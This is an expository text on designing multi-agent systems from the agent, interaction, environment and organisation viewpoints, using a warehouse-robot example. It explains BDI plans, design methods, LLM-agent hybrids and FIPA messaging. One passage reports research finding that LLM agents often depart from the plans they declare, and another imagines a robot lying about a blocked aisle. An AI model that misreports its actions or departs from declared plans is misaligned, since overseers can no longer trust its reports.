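# Engineering multi-agent systems from four viewpoints: agent, interaction, environment and organisation

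## Multi-agent systems and the four viewpoints

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment. An agent is a program that perceives its environment and decides for itself how to pursue its goals. Some agents control a robot or a heating unit, while others act only within software, such as a program that bids in an online auction. Engineers use multi-agent systems when knowledge and decision-making are spread across many places. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Systems and Multi-Agent Oriented Programming* (Boissier and Nardin, 2024) gives smart cities, power grids and manufacturing as typical cases. A single program in charge of a whole power grid would have to collect all the information held in every part of the grid, and somebody would have to revise the program whenever a part changed.

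In 1989, Durfee and Lesser defined a multi-agent system as a loose network of problem solvers that together tackle problems beyond the reach of any one of them. *Multi-Agent Oriented Programming using JaCaMo* (Hübner, Bordini and colleagues, 2021) still uses their wording. Read strictly, this definition excludes two delivery robots that could each finish the round alone, and later definitions drop the condition. Demazeau and Müller started from the single agent instead. Their 1990 definition, as reported in *Un modèle générique pour les organisations dynamiques en univers multi-agent* (Lacomme, 2011), describes an agent as a real or virtual entity that sits in an environment, can perceive and act there, can interact with other agents, and behaves autonomously. This definition refers to an environment and other agents, so it is impossible to fully define one agent without describing things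 outside it.

### Why object-oriented methods fell short

In the 1990s many software designers thought of programs as collections of objects. An object bundles some data with the procedures that work on them, and it runs a procedure whenever another part of the program calls it. For example, a warehouse door modelled as an object opens on the call "open". An agent instead decides whether to act on a request, so a robot modelled as an agent checks its battery when it receives the message "fetch pallet 12" and may decline.

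Boissier, Bordini and colleagues make much the same distinction within a multi-agent system in *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems*, separating agents from artefacts, the passive tools and resources that agents use. An agent can operate an artefact directly, but it can only send messages to another agent, which decides for itself whether to believe the information or take on the task.

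This makes a system harder to plan. In *Méthodes orientées agent et multi-agent*, a survey of design methods, Bernon, Gleizes and Picard point out that a designer can fix the rules of interaction between agents in advance, but not the order in which the agents will interact. They conclude that object-oriented methods cannot be applied directly. They also report that, as of 1998 and 1999, developers had built most existing applications ad hoc and entirely from scratch, which took a lot of time.

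The argument for distinguishing agents from objects is stronger for design than for code. Several teams kept the diagrams and development cycles of object-oriented work and added agents to them. Bernon and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that an agent, once programmed, has nothing that an object lacks. They doubt it, because a programmer who codes agents as objects still needs special rules for translating agents into objects. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open how much a developer gains from keeping the two separate in the code.

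Developers who started from scratch each time lacked a methodology, which is a set of concepts, models and ordered steps that lead from requirements to a design. According to the survey, the usual steps are requirements, analysis, design, development and maintenance. For a multi-agent system, the essential part of analysis is identifying the agents and defining how they interact.

A methodology usually has an underlying metamodel, which describes the kinds of element a design may contain and how they may relate. Lacomme explains a metamodel as the model of a language, in his case a language for describing organisations, so it is comparable to a grammar. For example, a designer can specify in a model that robot 7 works as a picker on the night shift because the metamodel includes the general rules that agents can hold roles and that roles belong to groups. In the metamodel that Boissier and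 Nardin teach, agents have beliefs, goals and plans, while artefacts have operations and properties that agents can observe. Giving a goal to a stock list, which is an artefact, would break these rules, and a software tool could catch the mistake.

### One warehouse, four viewpoints

A warehouse might use ten mobile robots to fetch goods from shelves. A shared stock list shows where each item is. When an order comes in, the robots bid for the job by stating how far they would have to drive, and the one with the shortest distance gets it. A shift supervisor, who may be a person or a program, sets priorities and steps in when something breaks.

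A designer who takes the agent viewpoint considers what a single robot perceives, what it believes about the aisles, what its goals are and how it chooses its next move. If the designer works only on the bidding and the chain of command, the jobs go to the right robots, but a robot that wins a job stops at the first fallen box in an aisle because it has no plan for a blocked path.

The interaction viewpoint covers which agents may send which messages, when they may send them, and what follows from them. Mistakes in this part of the design can hurt performance even when the robots are excellent. Suppose two jobs arrive together, one at shelf X and one at shelf Y, and each robot can carry one job at a time. Robot 1 is 10 metres from X and 20 metres from Y. Robot 2 is 15 metres from X and 60 metres from Y, and the other eight are busy. If the system auctions X first, robot 1 wins it with a bid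 of 10, robot 2 gets Y, and they drive 70 metres in total. If the system auctions Y first, robot 1 wins it with a bid of 20, robot 2 gets X, and they drive 35 metres. The robots run the same programs and bid honestly in both cases, so a description of the robots alone would not be enough to predict either total.

The environment is everything in the building that is neither a robot nor a message, such as the aisles, the charging points and the stock list. Boissier and Nardin define it as the shared medium that provides the conditions for agents to exist and act. Without a shared list, each robot must keep its own copy and report every pick to the nine others, so a hundred picks require nine hundred messages instead of a hundred entries in one list. If one message is lost, two robots may set off for the same last box. Designers who think only in agents tend to fix this by turning the list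 into an eleventh agent, although a list has no need to decide whether to answer a query. Researchers recognised the problem rather late. In *Agent Environments for Multi-Agent Systems*, Weyns, Michel and colleagues connect this recognition with a series of workshops from 2004 to 2006, which grew out of researchers' increasing awareness that agent systems consist of more than agents.

The supervisor belongs to the organisation viewpoint, in which the designer describes positions, their rights and duties, and the rules that apply to whoever fills them. The position of supervisor remains when the person filling it goes home. Suppose robot 3 wins a job and breaks down on the way. The bidding rule has already assigned the job, so the order stays with the broken robot unless somebody has the authority to take it back. The rule also can't prioritise an urgent order for medicines at the far end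 of the hall, because it compares only distances.

Not every system needs all four descriptions in full. Lacomme gives the example of an ant colony, where the ants all behave alike, so a general account of their behaviour and exchanges is feasible. When agents differ in their abilities, objectives and functions, an account at this local level may no longer be enough, and a description of the organisation provides the overview. Ten robots from four manufacturers, some on loan from a contractor, would probably need a supervisor, while ten identical robots on a quiet shift could perhaps manage without one.

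The boundaries also leave the designer some choice. For example, if robots must recharge when they have less than a fifth of their battery left, the designer can write this rule into each robot's program, make it a norm that binds anyone in the role of picker, or build job terminals that reject bids from robots with low batteries. Boissier and colleagues work through such alternatives in code and show that emphasising a different dimension produces a different solution to the same problem. In the warehouse, the differences would show when a contractor's robot arrived without the rule in its program. The norm and the terminals would still apply to it. The robot could break the norm, because an autonomous agent chooses whether to comply with an organisation's rules, but the terminals would still reject its bids when its battery was low.

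### Demazeau's Vowels

Yves Demazeau, a researcher in Grenoble, proposed the four-way division in a 1995 conference paper, *From Interactions to Collective Behaviour in Agent-Based Systems*. The approach is called Vowels (*Voyelles* in French), after the initials of agent, environment, interaction and organisation. A later version adds U for the user. Ricordel and Demazeau later built software based on the approach, described in *Volcano, a Vowels-Oriented Multi-agent Platform* (2002). The approach is based on three principles.

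The principle of composition states what a system consists of:

Multi-agent system = A + E + I + O

The plus sign means "together with". In Lacomme's account, A covers the internal workings of the active entities; E covers the passive entities and where the agents are; I covers the channels and protocols of communication; and O covers the structure of the system and the relations between agents, including how these change. He wants the four descriptions to be independent of one another so that an analyst can study a system even when one part is closed to inspection. For example, the code of the contractor's robots is secret, but anyone can write down the bids they may make and the role they fill.

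The second principle concerns what the system does:

Function of the system = sum of the agents' functions + collective function

In the warehouse, each robot contributes the ability to drive and carry. The choice between 35 metres and 70 is a property of the whole system, not of any single robot. Demazeau's principle treats what the collective adds as a gain. Lacomme writes more cautiously that global behaviour is not a direct sum of local behaviours. His version is the safer guide, because ten robots that all take the shortest route may jam the main aisle and deliver less than five would.

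Under the third principle, recursion, a whole multi-agent system can count as one agent in a larger system. A supplier or haulage firm can treat the warehouse as a single agent that perceives orders, accepts some and refuses others, and negotiates delivery times. The designer of the supply chain can then ignore the robots, and the designer of the robots can mostly ignore the supply chain. This works as long as the warehouse's commitments are consistent. If two robots could each promise the same loading bay to a different haulier, outside firms would be dealing with ten agents instead of one. Recursion therefore depends on a rule inside the system about who can make commitments on behalf of the whole.

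Demazeau also used the letters to express priorities, and Bernon and colleagues cite two of his formulas. In his view, computer science works in the order (((A + E) + I) + O), starting with the agents and their environment, then adding interactions and finally the organisation. Economics would work in the order (((O + I) + E) + A), starting with the organisation and ending with the individuals. A robotics engineer and an operations manager would probably approach the warehouse in the first and second order respectively.

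Bernon and colleagues find it hard to classify Vowels as a method at all, because it gives few technical instructions and leaves the designer free to choose any notation or model for each letter. They consider this freedom a drawback because a method is meant to be teachable, and newcomers to Vowels have to read through earlier projects, mostly doctoral theses, to learn which models to use. They leave it out of their comparison table. Lacomme, whose thesis Demazeau supervised, however, judges it the most suitable of thirteen methods for his own purpose because it constrains him least. He and Bernon's group agree that Vowels prescribes little, which helps someone who wants to add a new model of organisations but would leave a team with a delivery date to fill the gaps itself.

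### Three uses of the same four words

Authors do several different things with the four viewpoints, and evidence for one use does not count for the others.

Gürcan (2024), in *LLM-Augmented Agent-Based Modelling for Social Simulations*, groups existing methodologies as agent-oriented, interaction-oriented, environment-oriented or organisation-oriented, according to what their designers put first. Most methodologies also cover other viewpoints. Bernon and colleagues found that the methods they compared commonly used roles and interactions but very often left out the environment. The four viewpoints are useful for spotting such gaps.

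Others use the viewpoints to structure a design, as in the warehouse. *MASK* presents a toolbox with one compartment for each vowel. With it, analysis can begin from any of the four, but the design stage has to bring them all together in a working system. Boissier and Nardin give their students a smaller exercise, a room whose temperature should follow the preferences of the people in it. The connection to the heating and cooling device goes into the environment, and the strategy for reaching the right temperature goes into an agent. The device can then be replaced without changing the strategy, provided the new one offers the same operations. Boissier and colleagues program with only three dimensions and treat interaction as something that runs between and within them. They complain that designers used to draw up concepts such as roles but had no counterpart for them in the programming language,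 so the structure was lost in the running system. Platforms such as Volcano and JaCaMo are attempts to preserve it.

The remaining use of the viewpoints is to ground a model. Boissier and Nardin separate engineering, where people use models to build something new, from simulation, where they use models to describe and analyse a system that already exists. A simulation needs a conceptual baseline, meaning the agreed concepts, assumptions and relationships that the model is built on and that others use to interpret it. Gürcan looks for this baseline among the four viewpoints. An engineer designing a warehouse decides whether it has a supervisor, while a modeller simulating a real warehouse with human staff has to observe whether it has one. An engineer who forgets the supervisor will notice when the warehouse stalls, but a modeller who does so may get a simulation that runs smoothly and is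 wrong.

### Agents driven by language models

None of the definitions so far specifies how an agent makes decisions. In the systems of the 1990s and 2000s, programmers wrote the rules or plans for these decisions. In an LLM agent, the decisions come from a large language model (LLM). Gürcan defines an LLM as a function that takes a series of tokens, such as words or pieces of words, and finds which tokens are most likely to come next. By itself, the model has no access to anything outside its input and cannot act on its surroundings. It becomes part of an agent when an ordinary program connects it to memory and tools.

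In Boissier and Nardin's description, an agent repeatedly updates its knowledge with what it perceives, deliberates on that knowledge to arrive at a plan, and carries out the plan. In an LLM agent, the model does the deliberating. The surrounding program assembles a text from the agent's instructions, its goal, some notes from memory and the latest observation. The model returns text that names an action, such as a query to the stock list or a bid of 20 metres. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle. A long memory will not fit into one text, so many systems retrieve only what seems relevant. In the method Gürcan describes, a program cuts the stored documents into chunks, turns each chunk into a vector (a series of numbers representing its content), and inserts into the text the chunks whose vectors are closest to that of the current request.

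The main change for a designer is that an LLM agent's behaviour is harder to predict from its specification. A conventional robot has a line of code that sends it to the charger when the battery runs low, and an engineer can read and test that line. An LLM agent may have the same rule as a sentence in its instructions, which the model follows with some probability. Gürcan describes an LLM as a non-deterministic simulator that can play an endless range of characters. The same robot in the same aisle may therefore bid differently on two runs, and the same model can serve as picker in one agent and supervisor in another. An LLM agent society consists of many such agents running together over a longer period, to do work or to simulate people. Each member's instructions may combine its goal, the format for bids, a list of tools and a sentence about who can overrule whom, which puts all four viewpoints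 in a single block of prose, often with no mark of where one ends and the next begins.

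## The agent viewpoint: beliefs, goals and plans

The best-known design for a single agent is belief-desire-intention, or BDI. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents, and programmers have built BDI systems since the late 1980s. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) defines beliefs as the agent's view of the world, itself and other agents, which may be partial or wrong. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are states of the world that the agent would like to bring about. They may conflict, as when a warehouse robot wants to deliver a box and recharge at the same time. Intentions are the desires that the agent has adopted to pursue, and they must be consistent with one another. Most BDI systems also have a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. The agent picks a plan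 from the library instead of working out a new one.

Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe two opposing objections to the use of three attitudes. Decision theorists asked whether an agent needs all three, since it could in principle recalculate the best action at every moment from its beliefs and desires alone. But this takes time, and a robot halfway down an aisle might turn round whenever a small change in its estimates favoured another route. An intention keeps the robot on its course until there is a reason to reconsider, although a committed robot may carry on with an outdated plan. Sociologists and researchers in distributed AI asked whether three attitudes were enough, a doubt related to Jacques Ferber's later objection to agent-centred design.

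### Six cycles of one robot

AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao proposed in 1996, is a small programming language for BDI agents, and Jason is a practical interpreter for a variant of it. Boissier (2023), in *Multi-Agent Coordination*, gives the general form of a plan:

`event : context <- body`

The event is what sets the plan off, such as a new belief, a new goal or the failure of a goal. The context is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body lists what to do, which can include actions, changes to beliefs and further goals. A plus sign marks something new, an exclamation mark a goal to achieve, and the combination `-!` a goal that has failed. One of the warehouse robots might have these five plans, in slightly simplified notation:

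```
P1  +!fetch(Box) : charge >= 20
      <- !reach(Box); lift(Box); !bring_to_dock(Box)
P2  +!reach(Box) : not blocked(aisle1)
      <- drive(aisle1)
P3  +!reach(Box) : blocked(aisle1) & not blocked(aisle2)
      <- drive(aisle2)
P4  -!reach(Box) : true
      <- !reach(Box)
P5  +low_battery : true
      <- suspend(fetch); !charge; resume(fetch)
```

P1 applies when the robot acquires the goal of fetching a box and has at least 20 per cent charge. P4 makes the robot try again after a failure. When the charge drops below 20 per cent, the battery sensor adds a belief that triggers P5. The listing leaves out the plans for charging and for carrying the box to the dock.

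Jason runs these plans in a loop. In each cycle it perceives the environment, updates the beliefs, processes new messages and selects one event. It finds the plans whose trigger matches that event and keeps those whose context holds. It then turns one of these plans into a new intention or adds it to an existing one, selects an intention, and executes a single step of it. Suppose driving uses one percentage point of charge for every 2 metres and lifting a box uses three points. The table shows only the cycles in which something happens to the order, because a real interpreter would run many idle cycles while the robot drives.

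| Cycle | Charge and new beliefs | Event | Plan | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | New goal: fetch box 7 | P1 | Set the goal of reaching box 7 |
| 2 | 34% | New goal: reach box 7 | P2 | Drive down aisle 1; a fallen carton stops the robot after 6 metres |
| 3 | 31%, aisle 1 blocked | Failed goal: reach box 7 | P4 | Set the goal of reaching box 7 again |
| 4 | 31% | New goal: reach box 7 | P3 | Drive 20 metres by way of aisle 2 |
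| 5 | 21% | None | P1 continues | Lift box 7 |
| 6 | 18%, low battery | New belief: low battery | P5 | Suspend the delivery |

The robot keeps its goal of reaching the box after the plan for getting there fails. In cycle 4 it pursues the same goal as in cycle 2, but it now believes that aisle 1 is blocked, so a different plan applies. In cycle 6 the robot has two intentions, delivering and charging, and the table shows what happens if the interpreter advances charging first. If the interpreter had picked delivering, the robot would have set off for the dock with its battery at 18 per cent. Programmers can replace Jason's selection function if the order matters.

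The trace also shows two problems. First, the context of P1 no longer holds in cycle 6, but P1 remains in force because AgentSpeak tests a context only when it chooses a plan. Without P5, the robot would keep driving until its battery was flat. Second, P4 can cause an endless loop. If cartons block both aisles, neither P2 nor P3 applies, so the goal fails and P4 sets it again. Boissier calls this pattern blind commitment. His alternative, single-minded commitment, adds a condition under which the agent drops the goal, such as learning that the supervisor has given the order to another robot.

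P4 and P5 are also separate from P1, although all three concern the same job, so someone who reads only P1 will misjudge what the robot does. Language designers were still working on this problem in late 2026. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) is about putting such reactions inside the plan for the goal they serve.

### Three routes from requirements to plans

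A designer can easily write five plans by hand, but needs a procedure for finding the plans in a system with hundreds of agents. *Modelling and Design of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1996) proposes one that extends object-oriented modelling, so that ordinary software developers could learn it. The designer builds two sets of models. The external models describe the classes of agent and their interactions, and would suit almost any kind of agent. The internal models describe the beliefs, goals and plans of each class.

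The external work has four steps. First, the designer lists the roles in the application and how long each lasts, and sketches a hierarchy of agent classes. In the warehouse, the classes might be picker and supervisor. Second, the designer writes down each role's responsibilities and the services that fulfil them, such as fetching a box or reassigning an order. Third, the designer specifies the messages each service requires, their content, the events the agent must notice, and which agents control which others. Finally, the designer redraws the hierarchy, merges classes that share information or services, and decides which agents will exist.

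The internal work starts with the plans. For each goal, the designer lists the contexts in which it can arise, breaks it down into subgoals and actions for each context, and decides how to handle failure. The designer then defines every condition that the plans mention as a belief. While writing P3, for instance, the designer finds that the robot needs a belief about blocked aisles. A sensor or another agent must provide that information, so the designer has to go back to the external models. Kinny and Georgeff also require that every goal concern something the agent can hold beliefs about, and a software tool can check this.

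This method starts from roles and sets the boundaries between agents late. In an example from air traffic management, each aircraft agent contains three subagents: a predictor, a planner and a monitor. The predictor and the monitor keep separate beliefs about flight plans, and the subagents communicate by messages, as separate agents would. Kinny and Georgeff argue that designs built on goals will last longer because goals change less often than behaviour. This is plausible, and the carton in aisle 1 is a small example, but they support the claim with reasoning and worked examples and do not compare actual projects.

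Their plans are also a little richer than AgentSpeak's. A plan may have an abort condition, which the system monitors while the plan runs, so P1 could have stopped by itself at 19 per cent. When a plan for a goal fails, the system tries the other applicable plans in turn, so P4 is unnecessary. A designer can prevent this by marking the plan "noretry".

Prometheus, which Lin Padgham and Michael Winikoff developed in Melbourne, gives more attention to what enters and leaves the system. In the specification phase, the designer writes down the system's goals, some step-by-step scenarios of its intended behaviour, the percepts it receives from its environment and the actions by which it affects that environment. The designer then groups related goals, percepts and actions into functionalities, such as "handle blocked aisles". In architectural design, the designer combines functionalities into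 agent types, mainly according to which use the same data and which would otherwise have to exchange many messages. This phase produces a set of protocols and an overview diagram of agents, messages and shared data. Detailed design gives each agent type its capabilities, which are modules containing events, plans and data. Each plan description specifies the plan's trigger, context and steps, so it is already close to AgentSpeak code.

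Tropos starts earlier, with stakeholders and their goals. Mylopoulos (2019), in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, explains that design methods used to apply programming concepts to requirements, whereas Tropos applies requirements concepts to programming. He considers goals the only interesting concept that agents add to objects at design time, because beliefs correspond to an object's state and intentions exist only at run time.

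In the early requirements phase, the designer draws a diagram of the stakeholders and their goals, including vague ones such as "low-cost scheduling" for a system that arranges meetings. In the late requirements phase, the designer adds the planned system to the diagram as another actor that can take over some of the goals. Architectural design divides the system into further actors with their own responsibilities, such as an information gatherer, an updater and a retriever. Detailed design then specifies each actor in full.

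All of this follows one procedure. An actor can adopt each goal it wants, delegate it to an existing actor or delegate it to a new one. The designer can also split the goal into subgoals or declare it denied. In the warehouse, a pharmacy that wants its medicines today delegates this goal to the warehouse manager, who delegates it to a new dispatching system. The goal is then split into finding the boxes and bringing them to the dock. The procedure ends when all the initial goals are fulfilled, assuming that every actor fulfils the goals it takes on. This assumption is a weakness because a robot can break down with the medicines on board, and the diagram will not show what happens then unless the designer has added it.

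Designers can test part of a Tropos model before writing any code. They restate it in temporal logic, and a model checker searches the possible sequences of states for one that violates a desired property. In Mylopoulos's insurance example, the property was that a body shop makes the repair whenever the insurer covers it. The checker found a sequence of four states in which the insurer covered the claim and nobody repaired anything, because the model allowed a broken car to start working again by itself. Adding one rule fixed the problem. The checker can handle only a limited number of cars and claims at a time, and Mylopoulos does not settle how many are enough.

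### What explicit plans reveal and what they miss

The main benefit for whoever maintains the warehouse software is that the code for each reaction is easy to find. Boissier illustrates this with a robot that walks towards gold when it sees it and recharges when its battery is low. In his Java version, the same battery test appears at three places in the loops that move the robot. In Jason, low battery triggers one plan, and two other plans suspend and resume the search for gold. Boissier is one of the developers of JaCaMo, which incorporates Jason, and a careful Java programmer could gather the tests in one place, so the example shows a convenience more than a new ability. The convenience grows with the program. An engineer can make the robot handle a third aisle by adding a plan, without changing the code for the others.

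An engineer cannot tell what several plans will do together by reading them one at a time. In 2023 Boissier still listed debugging as a serious problem, along with development tools well behind those for object-oriented languages and a shortage of large real-world applications. The choice in cycle 6 is the kind that causes trouble, because both intentions are sensible and any fault lies in their order.

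A more basic limit is that someone has to anticipate every situation, which Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), regard as the main weakness of the approach. Suppose forklifts block both aisles but the robot could reach the box through the loading bay. It can drive there but has no plan for doing so. Classical planning programs can combine actions into new plans, but they need a formal model of what each action requires and changes, whereas in AgentSpeak `drive(aisle1)` is just a name for a piece of code. Such models take a lot of work to write and often don't exist for settings that change quickly.

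Agents can also ask each other for plans. In Boissier's lecture, an agent that has no plan for a goal asks a teacher agent, adds whatever it receives to its library and tries again. This helps only if somebody else foresaw the situation. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) derives plans from a logic for reasoning about what agents can achieve regardless of what others do. Most recent interest, however, is in large language models.

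### Language models inside the cycle

The hybrids differ in which part of the cycle the LLM handles. In ChatBDI, presented by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando in *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025), it handles only the messages. A translator connects people to existing Jason agents without changing the agents' reasoning cycle. It first sends each agent a few extra plans, which make the agent report the beliefs and triggers it knows. When a person types a sentence, the system finds the closest item in this vocabulary, and an LLM classifies the sentence as a statement, question or request, then fills in the content in the agent's notation. If nothing in the vocabulary is close enough, the person receives a "not understood" message. In a demonstration with a downloaded auction program, a human bidder won with his second bid, and the auctioneer treated him like any other agent.

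They also tested the translation on 229 sentences from ten domains, using small models that ran on a laptop. The system found the right vocabulary item in 82.9 per cent of cases and the right type of message in 63.6 per cent, but the exact content in only 25.2 per cent. The best model reached 45 per cent on content. Some errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, which a simple program could repair, and a larger model would probably do better. Still, a mistranslated statement does lasting harm. If a worker says that aisle 2 is blocked and the translator writes "aisle 1", the robot acquires a false belief and reasons correctly from it. Jason records the source of each belief, so an engineer can trace the error. Translating from the agents' language into ordinary language makes the agents easier to inspect, since a user can ask how an agent would handle an event and read its actual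 plan.

NatBDI goes one step further into the cycle. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes its beliefs and plan contexts as sentences, with a language model judging whether a plan's context follows from the agent's beliefs. A robot that believes "a carton is lying across aisle 1" could then reject a plan for when "the way through aisle 1 is clear", even though no programmer had connected the two phrases. The drawback is that an engineer can no longer be certain which plans apply.

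In *astra-langchain4j*, Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026) present a library for ASTRA, a language of the AgentSpeak family, that lets the body of a plan send a prompt to an LLM and use the reply. The prompt can include the agent's current beliefs. They successfully rebuilt a travel planner, in which four agents take turns to improve an itinerary, using a standard message protocol much older than LLMs. In noughts and crosses, their first LLM player sometimes chose occupied squares and consistently lost to a program that always takes the first free square. A version that first checked whether it was in danger of losing beat the simple program one day and lost to it on another. In a world of toy blocks, the model could not choose moves one at a time. It could write a whole sequence of moves for the tower a-b-c but not for b-a-d.

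Collier and colleagues conclude that LLMs are poor at complex reasoning. Their players ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024 that are much weaker than later ones, so the scores no longer support that conclusion. Their observations about design are less dated. For example, they note that a single agent with a few plans can often do what developers now build from several agents. A plan could also catch moves to occupied squares by checking the model's proposed move against the agent's beliefs before making it.

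Ciatto and colleagues use the LLM to extend the plan library. An agent without a suitable plan sends the model its goal, its beliefs, its existing plans and the actions it can perform, and receives new AgentSpeak plans. These may introduce new goals but can use only actions the agent can already perform. In their example, an agent on a grid has to reach its home and can see only the neighbouring squares. A good answer has three plans: the agent stops if it is at home, moves towards home if it is on a neighbouring square, and otherwise moves in a random free direction and tries again. The third plan introduces the goal of choosing a free direction, for which the agent has no plan, so it calls the model again to get one.

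This looks like the most promising way to divide the work in the blocked aisles problem. The model supplies general knowledge once, and the result is an ordinary plan that an engineer can read, correct and reuse. However, nothing in the example limits how long the random walk may take, so a robot with 18 per cent of its charge left could run out of power before the walk ends.

Most LLM agents have no BDI cycle, and any plan is simply text in the running log that the model reads. After cycle 6, the log of a robot run this way would contain charge readings of 34, 31, 21 and 18 per cent, and the model would have to pick out the current one, whereas a BDI agent would have replaced the old values. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that these agents lack a compact summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the next decision, and that more reasoning over raw text will not make up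 for this. The paper calls for the summary to include probabilities, which an ordinary BDI belief base also lacks.

Intentions are missing from LLM agents too. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the agents carried out all the steps in the declared order in 12 to 68 per cent of runs. They followed long plans least often. On a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73 per cent of its shortest plans and 6 per cent of those with more than ten steps. Leaving a plan can be sensible, as the carton in aisle 1 shows, so the researchers also compared success rates. When a fixed program enforced the type of plan the model had chosen, the success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on simulated household tasks and from 0.36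 to 0.44 on software repairs. The strongest mode on the household tasks runs several candidate plans and keeps the best result, so some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers of LLM agents are discarding concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary, although they accept that this may do no harm in simple systems with few agents. The results on enforcement partly support them. A plan in a prompt does not bind an agent the way an intention does, and enforcing the plan can help a great deal. But Oota and colleagues enforced plans with four ordinary control programs, without a BDI interpreter. Choosing well among the four programs was harder than enforcing the choice. On every benchmark, each model's own selections did worse than using the single best program for all tasks.

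## The interaction viewpoint: messages, protocols and commitments

A plan helps other agents only if they know about it and can rely on it. Robot 2 can ignore box 7 once it knows that robot 1 has taken the job, but if robot 1 then abandons it, the box stays on the shelf.

### Messages as actions

Agent languages draw on speech act theory, a philosophical account of speaking as a way of acting. When an umpire calls a batsman out, the call itself ends the innings. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, separate the type of a speech act from its content. "Aisle 2 is clear" is a report if a robot informs the supervisor of it, and an order if the supervisor requests it. The receiving program can use the type, which agent programmers call the performative, to identify the kind of message before it looks at the content.

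The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, had performatives such as "ask" and "tell", and developers could add their own. So many dialects appeared that agents from different projects often could not communicate. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, then issued a standard agent communication language, FIPA ACL. In slightly simplified notation, a supervisor might send this message:

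```
(request
  :sender    supervisor
  :receiver  robot3
  :content   (deliver box7 dock2)
  :protocol  fipa-request
  :conversation-id  order-567)
```

The robot can answer with "agree" or "refuse", and later with "inform" or "failure". The conversation number lets it tell this order apart from twenty others. FIPA requires only the performative, although most messages also need a sender, a receiver and some content.

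### The trouble with "inform"

A shared format is of little use if two companies interpret "inform" differently, so FIPA (2002) published a library that defines 22 performatives in formal logic. For agent *i* informing agent *j* of a statement φ, the definition is:

```
Precondition:     B(i, φ)  and not  B(i, Bif(j, φ) or Uif(j, φ))
Intended effect:  B(j, φ)
```

B(i, φ) means that *i* believes φ. Bif(j, φ) means that *j* either believes φ is true or believes it is false, and Uif(j, φ) means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. The sender must believe the statement and must not think the receiver already has a view on it. If the sender thinks the receiver is unsure, it should use "confirm" instead. The effect is only what the sender hopes for, since the receiver decides whether to trust the sender.

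Suppose the contractor's robot informs the dispatcher, the program that hands out jobs, that aisle 2 is blocked when it is clear. The robot followed the standard if a faulty sensor led it to believe the statement, but broke the standard if it lied to avoid a long drive. The message is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the robot followed the standard. The contractor keeps its code secret, and even someone who could read the code might find nothing in it that corresponds to a belief.

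This is Singh's main objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. Most applications involve independent agents built in different ways, and nobody has a uniform way to determine their beliefs and intentions. Nobody can therefore use a standard based on those beliefs to settle a dispute about which agent broke it. The definitions also rule out some ordinary behaviour. For example, a supervisor cannot use "inform" to repeat an agreed delivery time for the record, because the robot already knows it. FIPA's library also does not cover insincere agents, although a bidder often has a reason not to be frank.

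Others raised practical objections. Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004), in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, call FIPA's definitions complicated and contentious. Chopra and Singh add that a single broad meaning rarely suits a particular application, so developers build in extra meanings without documenting them. This would bring back, in a less visible form, the dialects that FIPA set out to prevent.

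The objection is much weaker inside a system with one owner. If all ten robots run on Jason, an engineer can inspect a robot's belief base to check whether the robot believed what it reported. Definitions based on beliefs also help a BDI programmer decide when an agent should send a message, but they fail as a public standard once the contractor's robots arrive.

### The contract net, step by step

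A protocol specifies which messages agents may exchange and under what conditions. The best-known protocol for sharing out work is the contract net. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers with no central control and tested it in a simulation of sensors that map vehicle traffic. Any computer can act as manager for one task and contractor for another. A contractor can also split its task and assign parts to other contractors, becoming their manager.

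Smith wanted managers and bidders to choose each other. In the traffic example, the managers looked for sensors spread across their area, while each sensor looked for the nearest manager to keep communication reliable. A sensor ranked the announcements it received and bid to the closest manager just before that manager's deadline. The managers then picked a suitable set of sensors from the bids.

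The version that FIPA (2002) standardised has four steps. In the warehouse, the dispatcher is the manager:

1. **Call.** The dispatcher sends each robot a call for proposals, which describes the job, any conditions and a deadline for replies.
2. **Bid or refusal.** Each robot either proposes to do the job on stated terms, such as a drive of 15 metres, or refuses.
3. **Award.** After the deadline, the dispatcher accepts one or more bids, or none, and rejects the rest.
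4. **Result.** A robot with an accepted bid reports that it has finished, with or without details, or that it has failed.

If all *n* robots answer, *b* of them bid and one wins, the messages add up as follows:

calls + replies + decisions + result = n + n + b + 1

If all n robots bid, the protocol takes 3n + 1 messages, or 31 for ten robots. If eight of the ten are busy and refuse, it takes 10 + 10 + 2 + 1 = 23. Smith's original version used fewer messages because it had no rejections and a manager could announce a task to everyone in one broadcast. With two bidders, work could start after four messages, made up of one announcement, two bids and an award. FIPA's version needs 22 to reach the same point, but the losing robot learns that it is free. Both versions need a deadline, because without one a broken robot could keep the dispatcher waiting for ever.

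The contract net does not prevent the 70-metre mistake from the first section, in which the system auctioned shelf X before shelf Y. If the dispatcher announces both jobs at once and each robot bids for the nearer one, both bid for X. Robot 1 wins with 10 metres, and robot 2 has to drive 60 metres to Y. To find the 35-metre solution, the dispatcher would need bids from both robots on both jobs. But FIPA makes bids binding, so a robot that can carry only one box would risk winning two. The designer has to add a rule for combined bids because FIPA's protocol has none. FIPA also does not specify what happens when a manager cancels work that is under way, or when one protocol runs inside another.

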